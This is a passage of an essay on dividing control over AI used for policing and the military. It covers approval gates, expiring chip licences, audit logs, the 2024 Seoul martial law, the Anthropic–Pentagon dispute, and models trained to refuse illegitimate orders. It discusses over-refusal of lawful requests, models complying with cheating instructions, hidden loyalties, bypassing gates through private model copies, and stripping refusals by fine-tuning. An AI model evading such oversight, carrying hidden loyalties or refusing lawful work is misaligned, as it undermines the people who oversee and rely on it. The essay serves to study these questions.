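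Expiring licences avoid some of this, because the overseers need only withhold the next one. In the FlexHEG design, a secure clock inside the device counts down to the licence's expiry. A new licence can arrive by any route, including a one-way link into an isolated data centre. If an overseer had no stop key, a legislature could still cut the ministry's budget or an electricity company could cut off its power, but these measures would be slow or drastic.

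A log key lets an outsider read records of what the system has done. FlexHEG chips might store fingerprints of their memory at random moments, and an auditor could later demand the full contents and check that they matched the fingerprints. The logs could stay sealed until something went wrong, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or become available after a delay. A three-month delay would protect most police investigations, but it would hide any abuse for that long.

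Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively, with software that flags suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. It says AI companies cannot do this monitoring because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. A court and a legislative committee should each be able to open the logs alone, because if both had to agree, either one could conceal an abuse by refusing. Separate access increases the risk of leaks, and a leaked log of police searches would reveal who the suspects are.

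### How much of this exists

| Design | What needs consent | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Single high-risk changes to a network | In use for eight months |
| Wu and colleagues (described below) | One exact action by an AI agent | Small test program for financial transfers |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Operations on model weights | Draft standard; companies could comply by 2028 or 2029 |
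| Petrie and colleagues (FlexHEG) | Chip licences, rule changes or large training runs | Unbuilt |
| Sastry and colleagues | Large training runs | Sketch |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Training, deployment and new permissions | Proposal for an institution |
| Forethought | Use of autonomous weapons | Policy idea |

The designs that could bind a government are the least developed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls FlexHEG "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler measures, such as offline licences, at the same time. The FlexHEG series estimates that a working version would take $10 million to $100 million of research. It suggests an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready within one to three years, while one that could resist a determined state would be much harder to build.

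### An order that needs two of three signatures

Suppose the police suspect eleven people of planning to bomb a railway station. They want an AI system to search for the suspects' faces on the city's 4,000 cameras for three days. By law, the system needs signatures from two of three bodies: the interior ministry, a court and a cross-party committee of the legislature.

On Monday at nine the police submit the order. It lists the eleven people, the cameras, the evidence, the exact version of the model and the team that will receive any matches. The order needs this much detail because an AI agent may turn a broad request into something its user never intended. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that approval should cover only the final action, with every important detail filled in. A separate program, the gate, checks the order before the AI system acts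 on it.

The gate first applies the law. Wu and colleagues distinguish a root policy from an operational policy, which can add restrictions but cannot weaken the root. For example, if a statute forbade face searches at polling stations, the police could extend the ban to hospitals but could not lift it. The gate also blocks an order if any required evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, but it cannot check whether the evidence is true.

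Each body then reads the order on a device from its own supplier, which avoids the shared false display that deceived Bybit's executives. The screen shows a police request to search 4,000 cameras for eleven named people until Thursday at nine. The ministry nearly always signs, because its own police made the request, so the order needs only one more signature, from either the court or the committee. As in a 2-of-3 scheme with one loyal appointee, a bad order is then almost twice as likely to be approved as it would be if one honest key-holder decided alone.

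Requiring the court to be one of the two signatories would remove that disadvantage. The court and the committee could still approve a search that the ministry opposed, which would help if a minister were the suspect. The committee should probably stay out of most individual cases, because politicians may leak names or pursue their rivals. It is better suited to approving general rules.

Once the court signs, the gate issues a permission for this search only. If an officer adds a twelfth name, the order's fingerprint changes and the signatures no longer match. The permission works only once, so a second police station cannot reuse it. Wu and colleagues tested this single-use rule with a small program for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same permission arrived at the same time, and exactly one succeeded.

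The permission ends on Thursday at nine, by a clock the police do not control. Any signatory can revoke it alone before then. Revocation stops new matches, but officers still know about the matches they have already seen. The gate therefore records who received each match and immediately sends copies of the log to the court and the committee. It also records refusals, so the ministry cannot quietly resubmit the same names with a slightly different list of cameras.

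If a bomb threat arrives at three in the morning and the judge does not answer, the duty police chief can start a search alone. The search can cover up to 20 names and run for up to 12 hours, and the gate alerts the court and the committee at once. Unless two bodies approve the search in that time, it stops and the police must delete the results. This exception would be dangerous without a limit on how often it can be used. Police could search 14,600 names a year with two emergencies a day, but only 720 with three a month. The gate should keep the count, since the police would be tempted to reset it.

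None of this would help if the police could bypass the gate. Wu and colleagues say their design cannot guarantee that every route to an action passes through it. A police force with its own copy of the model and a direct feed from the cameras could use the model without anyone's signature. The city's transport company might therefore run the gate and release video only when it received a valid permission, which the police would need even if they had copied the model.

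### Why a model is harder to lock than a warhead

Warheads are scarce and take rare materials and specialised factories to make. If someone steals one, the owner can discover the loss by counting. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more copies, so one unlocked copy can defeat the lock permanently.

Supporters of hardware controls reply that the weights are useless without chips, and chips are scarce enough to keep track of. If the weights decrypt only on approved chips, whoever controls the chips also controls the copies. This works against a thief, but less well against a state that can seize a data centre or force the manufacturer to approve more chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses a government that claims to have lost some chips and secretly runs them elsewhere. Overseers could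 refuse to license the missing chips, which would then stop working if the hardware resisted tampering.

A warhead also does roughly one thing, whereas a general model can do great harm through a series of innocent-looking requests. The police might ask for a list of union officials, then their phone numbers, then every phone near a certain café on Tuesday evening. Three different judges could each approve one request without realising that together they revealed who had attended a strike meeting. Oktenli makes the same point about autonomous weapons, where a check on each step can miss the purpose of the sequence. Similarly, Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips have no defence against someone combining permitted operations to smuggle out the weights.

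The gate could reduce this danger by showing each judge the earlier requests about the same people. It could also forbid the police to use results from one case in another. Neither measure would be perfect, because it is often hard to predict which facts will be harmful when combined.

Enforcement also involves far more decisions than controlling a nuclear arsenal, perhaps millions a year. *Faramesh* (2026) describes the general problem that AI agents propose actions much faster than people can review them. The usual response is to have key-holders approve a policy, which software then applies to each case. For example, a court might let the police search for stolen cars by number plate but not keep records of other vehicles.

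The court could then audit a random sample of searches. If 1% of a million searches broke the policy, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the police had used just 50 of the million searches to follow opposition politicians, a sample of that size would have only a 1.5% chance of including any of them. Approving policies is therefore reasonable for common, low-stakes searches. Searches involving politicians, journalists or judges would still need individual approval, and someone outside the police would have to keep the list of protected people.

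One way AI enforcement is easier to control than a warhead is that the key-holders can withdraw permission after it has been used. A surveillance system has to keep running to be useful, so requiring them to renew permission every month would let them reconsider after seeing the results.

### When the cryptography fails

All these designs depend on signatures that nobody can forge. Rainbow, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, was a finalist in NIST's search for a new standard, which began in 2017. In 2022, Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to recover secret keys at Rainbow's lowest security level. AI systems now find cryptographic weaknesses too, as Anthropic reported in July 2026 in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*.

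Rainbow was only a candidate when Beullens broke it. But the FlexHEG reports recommend quantum-resistant signatures for chips that might stay in use for years. If engineers had built Rainbow permanently into such chips, they would have had to replace the hardware. Key-splitting systems therefore need a way to change their algorithms.

An attacker who can forge signatures under the old algorithm can also forge approval for a new one. A safer device would, from the start, accept an order only if it had valid signatures of two unrelated kinds. If one kind were broken, the other would protect the system while the key-holders replaced the broken one.

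A ministry could also use a real flaw to justify an urgent security update that installs a new algorithm for which the ministry had made all the keys. To prevent this, each existing key-holder should create their own new key and approve it with the unbroken signature. The device should reject any emergency update that changes the list of key-holders or the number who must agree.

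## Refusal by officials, suppliers and AI models

A ruler who wants to arrest thousands of people has always needed many others to find, hold and guard them, and any of these helpers can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Split keys would add a new check to AI enforcement, but they might also have to replace this older one.

### A ruler's need for helpers

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects give him. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that AI could end this dependence. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, all of whom have some power to withhold their help. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed one person, that person would need almost nobody's support. Strikes would lose much of their force, and a new ruler could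 replace even the allies who had helped in the coup.

Robot soldiers could end up obeying illegal orders without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settles which comes first, so the robots will obey some illegal orders. A company executive could also secretly tell AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successor. The plotters might not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

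The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can do a soldier's work. AI enforcement could stop needing human helpers sooner, because much of the work is reading files and drawing up lists. One early effect would be to make illegal campaigns easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a campaign has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 100 people involved, there is a 63% chance that somebody will. If five engineers and a model can do the same work, the chance falls to 5%.

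The need for human cooperation was never a reliable check. Officers in Xinjiang reported errors in the lists produced by the region's policing platform, but the mass detentions went ahead. Refusing is dangerous, and someone who refuses alone may achieve nothing. But when South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, enough people hesitated at the same time to make a difference.

### Six hours in Seoul

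President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. The military's decree banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. But the constitution requires a president to end martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. Members rushed to the building to vote, and Yoon's commanders sent troops there.

| Who | Order or request | Response, mostly according to later testimony |
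|---|---|---|
| Kim Moon-sang, a colonel who controlled Seoul's restricted airspace | Let special forces' helicopters through | Withheld permission for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the flight |
| Kwak Jong-keun, special forces commander | Break into the chamber and drag members out | Did not have his troops do it |
| Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the capital's defence command | Remove members from the building | Told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge |
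| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Help to find and arrest politicians | Did not help |
| Counterintelligence officers | Seize the election commission's servers | Stalled after military lawyers objected |
| Police leaders | Close the Assembly's gates | Obeyed, though many members climbed the fence |

At about one in the morning, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers began to leave, and Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30.

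The vote ended martial law, but the delays probably made the vote possible. It needed 151 members, so the troops would have had to keep out or remove only 40 of the 190 present. The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight. Had they landed forty minutes earlier, the soldiers would have found fewer members in the building and fewer staff to barricade the doors. When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

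The vote also gave the reluctant officers a clear legal reason to stop. Without the vote, they might have obeyed by morning. Under Betts and Waxman's proposal for nuclear orders, a missing certificate would give American officers a similar reason.

Some of this evidence is self-serving, because several of the officers faced prosecution and had reason to stress their reluctance. Yoon denied ordering anyone to drag members out. But the helicopters' late arrival and the soldiers' failure to enter the chamber can be established without relying on anyone's memory.

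Automation could have removed several of these delays. Hong testified that the head of military counterintelligence read him a list of politicians and asked him to help trace them. A system with live access to phone locations could have found them in seconds without involving Hong. Kim held up the helicopters because he wanted to know what they were for. Software that checked only whether the request was authentic would have let them through at once.

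### Anthropic's two exceptions

Private companies supply much of the AI that governments use, so a supplier can also withhold its help. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has served American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

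*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the quarrel in detail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, answered that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

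Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

The Pentagon easily found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the department punishing Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On May 1, 64 days after Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX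 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

### Whether a company should have a veto

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A commander under attack could also reasonably object on practical grounds to phoning a supplier for permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction.

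Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate their terms, but disputed the department's right to punish a company for the terms the company had asked for.

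Both sides have a point. A company that could switch off a weapon during a battle would have power that nobody elected it to hold. But a contract that allows "all lawful uses" lets the department's own lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful. A contract that forbids mass surveillance can protect people while the law is unclear or out of date, though it would be better for a legislature to write the rule.

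Anthropic also had much less control than a veto would have given it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It had no start key, stop key or log key, and relied on the department to keep its promise. If an officer had used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic would probably not have known.

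Anthropic did have some power over changes to Claude, because only it could train the next version. The federal appeals court in Washington gave this power great weight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber." On that view, a supplier that cannot change a model already in use can still decide what its successor will refuse to do.

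### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first. The law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

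On September 25 the Washington appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered subversion and deception, but not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

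The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider bans are blocked. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny reported. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

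### Key-holders who can be replaced

Anthropic's refusal made its model unavailable for either use and made the disagreement public, but it did not prevent either use of AI. The department needed only one willing supplier, so the suppliers together worked like a 1-of-n scheme. If each of the eight replacements independently refused an abusive request 80% of the time, there would still be an 83% chance that at least one agreed.

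Punishment makes the next refusal less likely. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This is a common-cause failure, because one threat can influence every supplier at once. Judge Lin's ruling reduces the threat, but a company that wins in court may still lose customers during the months it waits.

Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several providers, so that one company's secretly disloyal model cannot control every weapon. But having several providers also makes it easier for a government to drop one that refuses an abusive order. A statute that imposed the same restrictions on all providers could avoid this drawback while keeping the security of many suppliers.

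A supplier has more power when it offers something rivals cannot match. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, had begun to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, by April, when the designation was in dispute. But a technical lead may last only months, and it gives a company bargaining power whether its demands are good or bad.

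### A model that refuses

If AI replaces the officials who might have refused, one response is to train the AI to refuse. Anthropic makes this argument in the January 2026 version of its constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. The company points out that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", such as soldiers and officials. It asks Claude to act as one of those hands and refuse to help, even when the request comes from Anthropic.

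Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is supposed to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering how the power is being gained, whether courts, elections and the press could still hold the person to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy. Winning an election would be legitimate, for example, but faking the result would not. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution forbids absolutely. Claude may refuse openly, but Anthropic does not want it to lie, sabotage the work or resist retraining. Its position is similar to that of a launch officer who refuses to turn his key but does not interfere with the other crews.

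Anthropic wrote the constitution for its generally available models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. According to Lin's ruling, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, while the version for national security agencies only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot read. The government customers with the most coercive power may therefore use models with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

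In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different standard, under which AI agents would obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law, even when their users tell them not to. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its user and willing to break the law when it can get away with it. They suggest that AI agents should have to meet this standard before governments give them official work. A police system built this way would refuse to search a home without a warrant, as a conscientious officer would.

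Little published evidence addresses whether models would refuse to help someone seize power, and the nearest good evidence concerns petty cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues had people delegate tasks such as reporting die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, human agents complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, and language models roughly 60% to 95%. The best safeguard they tested was an explicit ban on cheating added to the user's own request, which a leader planning an abuse would leave out.

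The experiment's models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which companies have since replaced, and a lie about a die roll is far less serious than a coup. Newer models may well refuse more often, especially when the harm is obvious. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a machine will hesitate where a person would.

### Retraining away a refusal

Whoever trains a model can usually remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues largely switched off refusal in 13 open models by removing a single pattern from the models' internal activity. Persuading a colonel to fire on a crowd is much harder, and each colonel has to be persuaded separately, while one change to a model applies to every copy.

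A government with its own copy of the weights could do the same. Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, makes open-source AI, according to DW. Once a company publishes its weights, no one can make later users keep the model's refusals.

Even without retraining a model, a leader with a private copy could try hundreds of wordings of a request until one worked, and the copy need not remember the earlier attempts. A plotter who sounds out the wrong general, by contrast, may end up in prison. Sending every refusal to an outside auditor would make repeated attempts riskier, provided that the leader could not run the model anywhere else.

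### Misjudging the law

A model often has as little information about the reasons for an order as Major Hering would have had in his missile capsule. It may receive a forged warrant, or a real one that a judge issued on false evidence. Laws also conflict and change, and lawyers disagree about them. A model that refused every doubtful order would be useless for ordinary police work.

Mistaken refusals could outnumber correct ones. Suppose a police force makes a million requests, of which 100 are unlawful. A model that refuses 95% of the unlawful requests and 1% of the lawful ones would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Officers would learn that refusals were almost always mistakes and would press for a way to bypass them. A similar problem arose on a small scale in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.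 Anthropic sensibly worked with the government to fix the problem, but a government could use the same process to complain about correct refusals.

One answer is to let the model refuse only in flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest legislators before a vote, and to send doubtful cases to a judge. A refusal would then be a temporary stop that the judge could overrule within hours, so the public would not depend on the model's reading of the law. In an emergency like the one in Seoul, even a few hours could give a parliament time to meet.

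### Standing to refuse

Hegseth's objection to Anthropic applies more strongly to an AI model. Nobody elected Claude, and no court can punish it for blocking a legitimate order. If one model served the whole government, a mistake in its training could also paralyse many agencies at once.

The objection is weaker when the model enforces rules that elected legislators wrote. Soldiers are also unelected, yet the law requires them to refuse clearly illegal orders. The objection is stronger when a company adds its own restrictions, as Anthropic did. Such restrictions may be wise, but a company that can train a model to refuse surveillance could also train it to refuse to investigate the company. A public body should therefore set the rules for a police model and let citizens read them.

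### Dividing control over the refusals

The reply to all three objections is to divide control over the model's training, using the kinds of approval rules already proposed for model updates. A legislature could approve the list of orders that the model must refuse, and a court could appoint the people who test it. The company would do the training, but the police could not install a new version until the testers had signed it. Forethought recommends supporting measures: tests by independent groups of whether models follow their published rules, audits of the training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security that can withstand the company's own senior executives.

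Under this arrangement, a police chief who disliked a model's refusal could not simply order a more obedient one. The chief would have to persuade the legislature to change the rule, or deceive the testers. The testers would need protection from dismissal.

A model's weights also stay the same until someone replaces them. If the legislature, the court and the company could not agree on a new version, the old one would remain in service and would still refuse the same requests. But it would gradually fall behind the models that criminals and foreign rivals were using, and each month the police would have a stronger argument for bringing in a model the testers had never examined.
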